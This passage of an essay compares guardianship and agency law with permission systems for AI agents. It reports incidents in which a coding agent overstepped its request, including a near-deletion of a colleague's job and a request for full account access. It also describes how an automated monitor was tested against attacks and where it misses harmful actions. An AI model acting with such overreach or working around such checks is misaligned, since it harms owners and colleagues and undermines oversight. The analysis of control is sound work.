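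In 2025, family courts opened about 177,000 files to check on guardians and another 209,000 to decide their pay. The pay decisions also help prevent theft, because the court examines the guardian's work before granting any money. Courts appointed only 2,108 supervisors that year, so for most wards the court is the only check on the guardian.

Locked accounts are now also available to people who keep some control of their money. Since October 2025, nine credit associations in Shizuoka prefecture have offered a version for curatorship and assistance with three accounts: one locked, one for the guardian's payments, and one that the ward can use alone. The shop could divide its money in the same way, with savings that no agent can access, an account for orders the owner has approved, and a small balance for the agent's routine purchases.

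### Missing reports in Texas and Minnesota

Annual reports help only if guardians file them and somebody reads them. A Texas state team reviews guardianship files court by court. In the 2025 fiscal year it reviewed 7,590 files and recommended closing 2,921, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. About a third of the remaining 4,669 did not meet the reporting rules. The annual report on the ward was missing in 23 percent of cases and the annual accounts in 40 percent. The reviewers also found 474 wards who had died but whose cases were still open.

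Texas as a whole probably does better, because most of these files came from 22 counties that the team chose for their poor results in earlier reviews. Compliance in those counties had improved by an average of 11 percent since the first visit. In first-time reviews of two other counties, the team recorded nine concerns about wards' well-being and no suspected fraud. This is weak evidence that no fraud occurred, since 43 percent of the cases there had no annual accounts that could have revealed it.

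The reviewers have also had lapses. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024) found that they had not told the courts about guardianships they found missing from the state's register. They had reported their concerns about guardians to the courts, but the auditors wanted them to follow up more on whether the courts had fixed the problems.

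In Minnesota, guardians must describe the ward's condition to the court every year. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) concluded that these reports were of limited use for monitoring and that the state did not sufficiently check on wards' safety and well-being. Each judicial district ran its own supervision with no central body responsible, and the auditors proposed creating one. The state's chief justice and court administrator replied that, without further direction in state law, some of this work was not the courts' responsibility.

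Both states had written duties that nobody consistently enforced. A firm can make the same mistake with AI agents by recording every approval but assigning no one to read the records.

### Approval fatigue

Some people who use AI agents approve hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting.

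The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since an attentive user would approve even more commands if 99 out of 100 were harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

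Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. An automated classifier, which labels actions as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so asking less often would not be enough. The experiment doesn't show whether they failed to read the command or read it and failed to see the danger. A comparison group that saw the same commands one at a time, with the question "is this dangerous?", would have shown which. The remedy depends on the answer, because rest would not help approvers who don't understand the command.

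The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The shop's owner also has an easier task, because anyone can see that 400 chairs is a lot, whereas a destructive command may differ from a routine one by a few characters. Still, the earlier cost comparison assumed that the owner stops half of the bad orders. If the owner stopped only 13.6 percent of them, checking orders afterwards would be better even if asking first cost nothing.

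Having a person check what the classifier lets through would have added almost nothing in this experiment. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers stopped six of them. Testers would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so people apparently tended to miss the same commands the classifier did.

Anthropic has a clear interest in these results because it sells the agent, and an agent that stops less often can do more work. The company reports that business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25 percent more code changes. But independent research on other kinds of work supports the general pattern. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that volunteers searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues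 found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer warnings about prescriptions. Neither result measures how often people who approve an agent's commands miss dangers, but both make it plausible that they miss rare ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps using manual approval for riskier work, and a language model graded the harm.

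Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. By June 2026, 43 percent of the agent's command-line users had a standing rule that let it run any program in a language such as Python. Because a short Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, such a rule lets the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks turned off.

### How auto mode decides

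Anthropic calls its automatic check "auto mode" and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which worked as follows:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions under narrow rules that the user has set. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python.
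2. Edits to files within the current project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, itself a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

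The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, trust unknown sources, skip reviews, or interfere with other people's work. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told the agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. Auto mode would block the deletion because the user never identified that job. The current version never approves some actions, such as sending secret data to an outsider. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

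The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action, and instructions an attacker hides in those files and pages don't reach it. However, if the agent proposes to cancel job 123, for example, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

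Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The quick first answer wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions. The second look reduced this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of the 52 harmful actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true share could easily be 10 or 30 percent. Anthropic had also used these cases to adjust the first stage, so the result may look better than it should.

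In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. German judges faced much the same question in the lottery winnings case. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

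Outside firms have tested auto mode too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models themselves.

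### A guardian's duties for a program

Several duties of a guardian have a rough counterpart in auto mode, though each lacks something that the law provides.

| Guardian's duty | Counterpart in auto mode | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Tests of how many dangerous actions get through | No outside body sets an acceptable rate |
| Respect for wishes | The classifier checks actions against the user's instructions | It has to guess what an unclear instruction means |
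| Avoiding conflicts of interest | The classifier doesn't see the agent's arguments | The same company makes both |
| Court permission for the gravest acts | Actions that auto mode never approves | The user can switch it off without a second person |
| Inventory | A list of trusted places, at first only the current project | Nobody else checks additions to the list |
| Dismissal | Return to manual approval after repeated blocks | The agent's behaviour triggers it, not the classifier's mistakes |

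The gap on conflicts of interest matters most. Japanese law bars a guardian's close relatives from supervising the guardian, but in the version Anthropic described, one Claude model judged another's actions. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, much as the testers and the classifier seem to have missed some of the same commands. For payments, a firm could add a second classifier from a different developer, but it would then have to share its data with another company.

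The developer also decides how cautious the classifier should be, and every unnecessary block annoys its customers. A guardian with a comparable conflict of interest would have to ask for a special representative. For software, the nearest substitute is testing by someone the developer doesn't pay.

A firm can do some of this testing itself by planting known errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large version of that check. If the approver, human or program, misses too many errors, the firm should replace it, as a court replaces a guardian.

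### When the agent knows more than the approver

Guardianship assumes that the guardian judges better than the ward, but the law does little to check this. Japanese courts consider a candidate's occupation, history and interests, along with the ward's own opinion. The code excludes only minors, bankrupts, guardians whom a court has dismissed, people who have sued the ward, and people whose whereabouts are unknown. The assumption usually holds, because most adults manage a bank account better than someone with advanced dementia.

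Human approval often fails as a check on AI agents. A shop owner who speaks no Italian cannot check a contract that the agent has negotiated in Italian, and few people can read a long command as fast as the model that wrote it. The owner could ask the agent to explain, but would then be relying on the agent whose judgement is in question. Approval given this way records who is responsible but does not provide an independent check.

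An agent that knows more about contracts than the owner may not know whether the storeroom is full or whether the owner plans to close the shop in spring, so its legal knowledge isn't enough reason to let it decide alone. An attacker who controls the agent could also use its knowledge of Italian contract law against the shop. The owner should therefore approve what the owner can judge: the purpose, the total cost, who receives money or information, and whether the shop can survive a mistake. The rest needs another check, for example by a lawyer for the contract or a separate program for the command.

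Programs have an advantage over people when the check is to compare an agent's action with the request. In another incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control over the whole account. A person would have had to know what that role allowed. Auto mode detected that the role went far beyond the request. In a third case, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down processes on about two thousand computing units, which would have destroyed training runs in progress.

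For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. But in one experiment, people missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if reviews are rare, the reviewer understands the system, and the prompt looks nothing like the hundreds of routine ones before it.

### Consent to plans and consent to steps

People rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of prompts, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. Plans are also easier to judge. The owner can tell whether the shop needs new chairs, but not whether the seventh of forty web requests is the right one.

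The percentages measure different things, though. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting another design or having changed their minds. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts but not in plans, so these data can't be used to tell whether plan reviewers would have caught more of them. The agent also writes the plan, so a person reviewing it sees little besides the agent's arguments, which auto mode hides from the classifier for good reason.

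Like a payment mandate, a plan works as consent only if it contains limits a program can check. For example, it might allow up to 40 stacking chairs from regular suppliers, for at most 2,000 euros including delivery, with no deposit. The owner reads these limits once, and the program then checks each step against them. The agent could still switch from one regular supplier to another without asking.

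Japan's locked accounts already divide consent in this way. The court approves a regular amount based on the ward's needs, the guardian spends it without further permission, and the bank refuses anything larger until the court agrees. If the court had to approve every purchase, it would soon do so as automatically as the testers approved commands.

Some steps need their own consent even under a good plan. For the shop, signing a long contract or sending out customer data would be comparable to selling a ward's home. The owner should see the exact contract or list of recipients just before the agent acts, because the supplier may have added terms since the plan was written.

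Asking people to approve a plan, and to approve a few serious steps separately, is therefore a better default than asking them to approve every step. The argument for this is based more on people having fewer decisions to make than on evidence that they read plans well. A fair experiment would hide the same harmful action in a plan for half of the participants and in a series of prompts for the other half, and count how many in each group stopped it.

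## Whose interests are protected and who pays

When a 17-year-old's parents cancel her order for 400 chairs, the seller has to return the deposit and take the chairs back, although the seller did nothing wrong. The law puts this loss on the seller because she would otherwise start adult life in debt for a decision she was not ready to make. When a shop's AI agent places the same order, the agent has no savings or adult life to protect. Its spending limit protects the shop's money, and a rule against sending out customer lists protects the customers.

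This difference in purpose is the most serious objection to using guardianship law as a model for AI permissions. A ward and an AI agent can both be banned from borrowing, but the ward's ban comes with a right to escape a loan made despite it, and someone else pays for that right. If a shop could escape its AI agent's contracts in the same way, its suppliers would bear the losses from the shop's choice of agent.

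Capacity law has sometimes protected people other than the ward. Ume defended the spendthrift provision in 1893 as a way to keep a man's wife and children from losing their home. But the property at risk was still the ward's own. When a ward makes a contract on someone else's behalf, Japanese and German law mostly withhold the right to cancel.

### Wards who act for others

If a shop sends the 17-year-old to buy chairs in its name, section 165 of the German code binds the shop to the purchase despite her age. Article 102 of the Japanese code has the same effect. The German rule does not cover children under seven, whose declarations are void.

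The Japanese drafters discussed the rule on 6 April 1894. As 清水 (2019) recounts in *民法一〇二条論*, the drafter Tomii Masaakira gave two reasons for it. The first was that the rights and duties go to the principal, so the representative has nothing to lose. The second was that a principal who thinks a minor fit for the job is free to take that risk.

清水 finds this incomplete because it explains why the law may let such a contract stand but not what this achieves. In 清水's view, the rule protects the other party, who can deal with a representative without checking the representative's age or looking for a court order. Representatives are also less automatically protected than Tomii suggested. People who act for someone without authority are normally liable to the other party, and wards escape this only because Article 117 exempts them. Lawmakers could have protected wards equally well by allowing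 cancellation, but they chose to let the contract stand.

All these reasons apply to an AI agent at least as strongly as to the girl. The agent has nothing to lose, and the owner chose it. A furniture maker that receives a hundred orders a day cannot examine the software behind each one. The rule in capacity law closest to an AI agent's purchase is therefore one that does not allow cancellation.

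### Principals who did not choose

Article 102 originally also covered parents and guardians, even though the people they represent do not choose them. Tomii admitted that his second reason did not apply to them. He thought a broad rule was convenient and expected other provisions to keep wards out of these roles.

Those provisions had gaps. In 1906 Japan's highest court heard the case of a quasi-incompetent parent who had taken out a loan while acting as a parent. The lower court had refused to cancel the loan on the ground that a representative needs no capacity to act. The highest court overturned the decision and held that such a parent could not exercise parental authority, because the law gives children representatives to protect them. Otherwise, it reasoned, a minor with a baby could not exercise parental authority but someone who had lost all judgement could.

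The 1999 reform made it more likely that a ward would also be someone's statutory representative. It stopped barring adult wards from becoming guardians, and it allowed courts to give curators and assistants the power to represent people. 清水 counts 21 combinations in which this might now happen, compared with about three under the original code.

Since April 2020, Article 102 has had an exception for acts that a ward performs as the statutory representative of another ward. The Ministry of Justice explains that the represented person did not choose the representative and would otherwise lack protection. If a father under curatorship sells his young daughter's land without his curator's consent, the daughter, among others, can now cancel the sale. 清水 argues that lawmakers should have left the article alone. If the article is meant to spare buyers from checking the representative's capacity,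 the exception works against that purpose, because buyers have to check again.

The exception matters for AI agents because it depends on who chose the representative. The shop's owner chose the agent, but a woman with dementia did not choose the AI agent her guardian uses to pay her bills. If that agent orders 400 chairs in her name, she has as good a reason for protection as the daughter, but the exception's wording does not cover her because software is not a person of limited capacity. She would probably have to claim compensation from the guardian for careless management.

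### The deposit of 5,400 euros

Suppose the shop doesn't want the chairs, and the seller agrees to cancel the order if it can keep the deposit. In Japan, the shop has a right to withdraw on these terms if the deposit counts as earnest money and the seller hasn't started to perform the contract. German law does not presume such a right.

The table shows who bears the loss under current law if whoever ordered for the shop had authority or appeared to have it.

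| Who placed the order | Whom the contract binds | Who bears the loss | What they can recover from whoever placed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 17-year-old, for herself and without consent | Nobody, once her parents reject it | The seller, who returns the deposit | Usually nothing beyond the goods or what is left of their value |
| A 17-year-old employee, for the shop | The shop | The shop | Little or nothing |
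| An adult employee, for the shop | The shop | The shop | Usually only part of the loss |
| An AI agent, for the shop | The shop | The shop | Nothing |

Employers bear most of the cost of their employees' mistakes. In 1976 Japan's Supreme Court let a company recover only a quarter of its loss from a driver who had caused an accident. German courts generally let employers recover nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence. The business profits from the work, so it also bears the normal risks of having people do it.

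An AI agent fits this pattern, except that the owner can seek compensation from the company that provided it, though that company's terms usually limit its liability. Product liability law does not help either. Japan's law covers software only as part of a physical product and requires harm to life, body or property. The EU's revised directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, covers software on its own but does not compensate purely financial losses, such as an unwanted order.

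A good argument for making providers pay more is that a small shop cannot inspect a language model, while the provider sees how it fails for thousands of customers. But the provider does not know how many chairs this shop can use, and the owner could have set a limit in a minute. A fair division would depend on the cause. The provider should pay if the agent ordered twice because it lost track of its first order, and the owner should pay if they gave the agent an unlimited card and a vague instruction.

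### Mistakes by people and by agents

German scholars agree more on the result, that the order normally binds the shop, than on the reason. The reason determines whether the shop can cancel for a mistake. *AIを利用した意思表示と錯誤取消に関する一考察* (中谷, 2025) compares three theories.

**The tool theory.** Cornelius compares an AI agent to a vending machine, whose owner makes an offer to anyone with a coin without knowing who will accept it or when. An AI agent decides more for itself, but only within limits that its user set, so its declarations count as the user's. The user can cancel only for a human slip that goes straight into the order, such as typing 400 instead of 40, and never for the agent's own errors.

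**The reliance theory.** Dornis objects that once the agent is running, its user has no intention about any particular order. Drawing on capacity law, Dornis compares the agent's acts to those of a representative who lacks capacity, which do not bind the principal. The user is still liable because using the agent created trust, much like someone who hands over a signed blank form. A seller who should have noticed an obvious malfunction is not protected, but otherwise the user cannot cancel an order because of a mistake.

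**The representative theory.** Zimmermann would apply the rules on human representatives by analogy. Under section 166 of the German code, the representative's mistake is generally the one that counts. If the agent had decided on 40 chairs but sent an order for 400, the shop could cancel but would have to compensate the seller for what it had spent in reliance on the order. If the seller had spent 600 euros on packing and transport, the shop would get back 4,800 euros of its deposit.

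Dornis would also release the user if an outsider had manipulated the agent. This seems wrong for a purchasing agent, because the seller cannot see instructions that an attacker hid in an email to the shop, while the owner could have limited what the agent was able to order.

Zimmermann's solution is the fairest for slips, because the seller recovers its costs. It also follows the general German rule, which lets even a grossly careless person cancel a contract for a mistake if they pay such compensation. It would be hard to apply unless the shop had records of what the agent was trying to do. A plan for 40 chairs followed by an order for 400 would be good evidence of a slip. If the plan was also for 400, the agent made a bad decision, and none of the three theories would release the shop.

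Zimmermann draws on capacity law again in making an exception for obviously inadequate technology. Section 165 requires a human representative to have at least limited capacity. A contract made by a representative with none is normally void, and applying that rule to AI agents would let a shop escape a contract because its agent was so bad. Zimmermann avoids this by relying on a 1991 case in which nobody had recognised that a company's managing director lacked capacity. The company could be bound because the director had appeared competent. A shop that used a hopeless agent would likewise be bound by the contract and could not cancel it because of the agent's mistakes.

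### Harm to outsiders in the Japanese guide

Customers and strangers can also lose money through an AI agent. In April 2026 Japan's economy ministry published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to civil liability for the use of AI. It deals mainly with harm to third parties under existing tort law and does not bind the courts. If an AI system performs worse than its provider promised and the user loses money, the guide leaves the matter to the contract between them, so it gives the shop little help with its deposit.

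The guide distinguishes AI that supports a person's decision from AI that replaces it. When the AI supports the decision, courts can ask whether the person used its output carefully, as they would with any other source of advice. When the AI replaces the decision, there may be no human decision to examine, and the guide's test is then whether the business set up and ran the whole process properly.

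This test comes from two Supreme Court decisions on cash machines. In 1993 the court held that a bank was generally not liable if a thief used a genuine card and the correct PIN. In 2003 it added that, to avoid liability, the bank must have done what it could across the whole system to prevent such withdrawals.

In one of the guide's examples, a customer support AI agent wrongly tells a customer that a product qualifies for a public subsidy, and the customer buys it. To count as a replacement for staff, the agent must meet a real need, such as shorter waits or answers at night. The whole process, including transfers to human staff, must also be at least as accurate as an ordinary person doing the same job. If the company meets these conditions and takes reasonable precautions, a court is less likely to find it negligent for a single wrong answer.

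This could leave the customer worse off than if a human had made the mistake. Japanese employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and courts almost never accept the defence that the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. A well-run company can therefore be liable for a careless employee's wrong answer, but if a well-run AI system gives the same answer, there may be nobody to pay. The customer may still be able to cancel the purchase, because consumer law lets people withdraw from a contract if the trader misstated an important fact, even if the trader wasn't negligent. Someone who had no contract with the company could not do so.

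The ministry considers it too early to settle in detail who is responsible for AI agents, because the answer depends heavily on the technology and how it is used. Guardianship law offers little help here, because it protects the ward's property and leaves injuries to others mostly to tort law.

### Agency law and its limits

Agency law starts from the right purpose, which is to protect both the principal and the people who deal with the agent. It does not let principals keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones. If it did, Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, nobody could rely on an agent, and principals would lose the benefit of having one. They cite a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its AI software had quoted.

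Agency law can also deal with unclear instructions. In one example, an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning pays 150 dollars for a courier, although the post would have cost 75. The assistant probably had authority because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed that the employer would agree. A consent list has no such test. Under an instruction to "restock chairs", ordering 40 might be reasonable, but ordering 400 would not be unless a hotel had just ordered that many.

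American agency law applies to AI only by analogy because, as Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents*, it requires an agent to be a person or another entity that can hold rights and duties. Its usual means of control also work badly on AI, because the threat of dismissal or damages does not deter software, and software may act too fast for anyone to supervise. Designers could make an agent respond to financial incentives of its own, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

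Kolt also notes that human agents often cause harm because of their motives, while AI agents often do so because they lack competence. Guardianship is the better model here because it was made for people who may mean well but judge badly. Desai and Riedl, who treat AI agents as tools, respond to the same weakness with technology. They rely partly on the interfaces through which programs communicate, since an agent can buy only what the seller's system lets it buy. Such an interface can restrict what an agent orders through a form, but not what it promises a customer in an email, such as free delivery.

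### Partial legal capacity

Another group of scholars would give AI agents a limited legal status. Teubner, whose argument 中谷 summarises, compares an AI agent to a Roman slave who acts independently but on a master's behalf. The agent would have only the capacity it needs to represent its principal. It would make declarations in the principal's name, and any resulting contract would bind the principal directly.

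Schirmer, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, defends a similar status, partial legal capacity, as a way to avoid what he calls the "humanization trap". Something with partial legal capacity gets only the rights that someone has justified giving it, whereas a full legal person gets every right, including worker protection and constitutional rights, unless someone justifies withholding it. German law already grants partial legal capacity to companies that are still being founded, so they can sign leases and hire staff before they are registered.

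This is a good reason to prefer partial capacity to full personhood, but not a reason to grant either. The legal theorist Marietta Auer considers partial capacity unnecessary and unsuitable for software. In the chair example, the tool and reliance theories already bind the shop. Partial capacity also wouldn't give the seller anyone new worth suing, because the agent would still have no money.

Mocanu argues that partial capacity makes sense only if legal personhood is a bundle of separate elements that the law can grant individually, and proposes treating personhood as a matter of degree. This matches how permissions work better than a choice between person and thing does. But deciding that an agent has two elements of personhood rather than five does not determine whether the shop or the seller pays when an order goes wrong.

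### The slave's separate fund

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo deals with payment more directly by proposing a digital version of the Roman *peculium*. A slave could own nothing, but a master could let him manage a fund and trade with it. Creditors could sue the master for the slave's debts up to the value of the fund, minus what the slave owed the master. Beyond that limit, the master was liable for any benefit he had received from the deal, and for the whole debt if he had authorised it.

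Suppose the shop's agent has a fund of 10,000 euros. The deposit reduces it to 4,600, and the seller is still owed 12,600. If the seller has delivered the chairs and cannot recover them, it gets 4,600 euros from the fund and loses the remaining 8,000, unless the shop has benefited from the chairs. If the owner approved the order, the shop owes the full 12,600.

The fund limits what creditors can claim, unlike a prepaid card, which limits what the agent can pay. The limit on claims would give sellers a reason to ask for proof of approval before accepting large orders. They would also need to know how much money the fund held and whether other sellers had claims on it.

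But the fund gives the owner a bad incentive to never look at orders, because approving one would expose the shop to unlimited liability. Roman law addressed this problem by making anyone who put a slave in charge of a business fully liable for the contracts the slave made in running it. An agent whose job is to buy the shop's stock resembles such a manager, so a Roman seller would probably have recovered the full price of the chairs.

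These rules served the master and his creditors even though the slave was a human being, which makes Roman slavery abhorrent. But the fund needs less adaptation for AI agents than guardianship does, because nobody designed it to protect the slave who managed it.

### Guardians for orphan agents

Guardianship could also be a legal status for AI agents, with a guardian whom courts could hold responsible. Leibo and colleagues object that an agent could become an "orphan" that keeps running after its guardian has died or disappeared.

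When a human ward loses a guardian, the family court appoints a new one because the ward still needs care. When a purchasing agent is left without a supervisor, the best response is to stop it, because it needs no care and may keep ordering printer paper for a shop that has closed. Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, compares forgotten agents to space junk that can collide with working satellites.

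Japanese law has a more suitable model in the administrator of an absent person's property. If someone disappears without leaving anyone in charge, a creditor or another interested person can ask the family court to appoint an administrator. The administrator could switch off the AI agent, deal with its open orders and preserve what remains for the owner and the creditors. The rule for death should be simpler. A representative's authority generally ends in Japan when the principal dies, and an AI agent's permissions could likewise end if no living person renewed them.

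Neither solution works if the owner is anonymous and nobody can find the computer that the agent runs on. The default legal status that Leibo and colleagues suggest for such systems might let a victim sue for any money the agent controls. A court would still need a bank, a hosting company or someone else within its jurisdiction to carry out the judgment.

### Procedure without the protective purpose

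Defenders of the comparison can accept that an AI agent needs no protection and still borrow guardianship procedures, because a list of acts that need approval can protect a shop as well as it protects a ward.

German law is good evidence for this reply because it shows that the same procedure can serve a different purpose. If an adult employee signs a contract for the shop without authority, the contract is pending until the shop approves it. The seller can demand an answer or withdraw under almost the same rules as for a minor's contract, although everyone involved is an adult with full capacity.

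Japanese law also uses a similar procedure for a ward's contracts and for contracts made without a principal's authority, but silence has different effects. A guardian's silence usually ratifies the ward's contract, while a principal's silence counts as refusal because the unauthorised contract never bound the principal.

The table applies the change of purpose to each of the main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Purpose for a ward | Result for an AI agent |
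|---|---|---|
| List of acts that need consent | Protects the ward's property | Works, but needs added entries for harm to outsiders |
| Standing permission | Leaves the ward some freedom | Works, and the owner can withdraw it freely |
| Holding an act until approval | Keeps the ward from owing anything | Works if the act has not yet affected anyone else |
| Ratification with a deadline | Settles whether the act stands | Works, as it does in agency law |
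| Cancellation after the act | Frees the ward at the seller's cost | Fails unless the seller agreed to it |
| Repaying only the remaining benefit | Protects a ward who wasted the money | Fails |
| Appeal against a refusal | Protects the ward's choices | Works only as a check on the approver's mistakes |
| Duties of the guardian | Protect the ward from the guardian | Work, with the principal in the ward's place |

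Cancellation does not work for AI agents' transactions because it takes something from a person who had no part in choosing the agent. The long time limits for cancelling do not suit them either. A Japanese ward can have five years to cancel because she may not have understood her position, or may have depended on the person who exploited her. A shop owner who sees that an agent has ordered 400 chairs has neither reason to delay, and should object the same day.

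The rule on remaining benefit would be even harder to justify for a business. A shop whose agent wasted a supplier's refund on advertising does not deserve the leniency that the law gives a ward who squandered money.

A consent list works for AI agents too, but it needs different contents. Article 13 includes guarantees and house sales because they can ruin the ward. It does not include sending a stranger's medical records to a newspaper, which might not harm the ward at all. An agent's owner who followed the same reasoning would leave out acts that mainly hurt other people.

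The change of purpose also affects who should write the list. Parliament and the courts decide which acts need a curator's consent, and the curator cannot shorten the list to save time, but the owner of an AI agent can. That is reasonable for the shop's own money, because the owner bears the loss from a careless limit, but not for customers' data, because the customers bear the risk when the owner drops an approval to save time. For acts that mainly endanger outsiders, the minimum limits should come from the law or from someone who does not profit from loosening them.

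### AI systems with interests of their own

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that certain AI systems may have interests of their own, now or in the future. Schirmer accepts that AI systems might one day need protection from their masters, but does not consider this urgent. If they did need it, guardianship would return to its original purpose of protecting the ward, and several of the arguments above would change.

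The shop's owner would have a conflict of interest as the agent's guardian, because the owner profits from every hour the agent works. A firm would have to give a reason for keeping a capable system under tight restrictions, which it does not have to do today. Some restrictions might still be justified to protect people, just as the law limits what competent adults may do to others. But the system might need its own money or legal claims for the protection of its interests to mean much, and Kolt's warning about agents that care about their own resources would then apply.

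A guardian would also have to find out what the system wants. Japanese guardians can ask the ward, talk to relatives and look at how the ward used to live. But a language model learned to talk about its wishes through training its developer designed. If it asks for more work or says it does not mind being switched off, the guardian cannot tell from the answer alone whether it reflects an interest or only that training.
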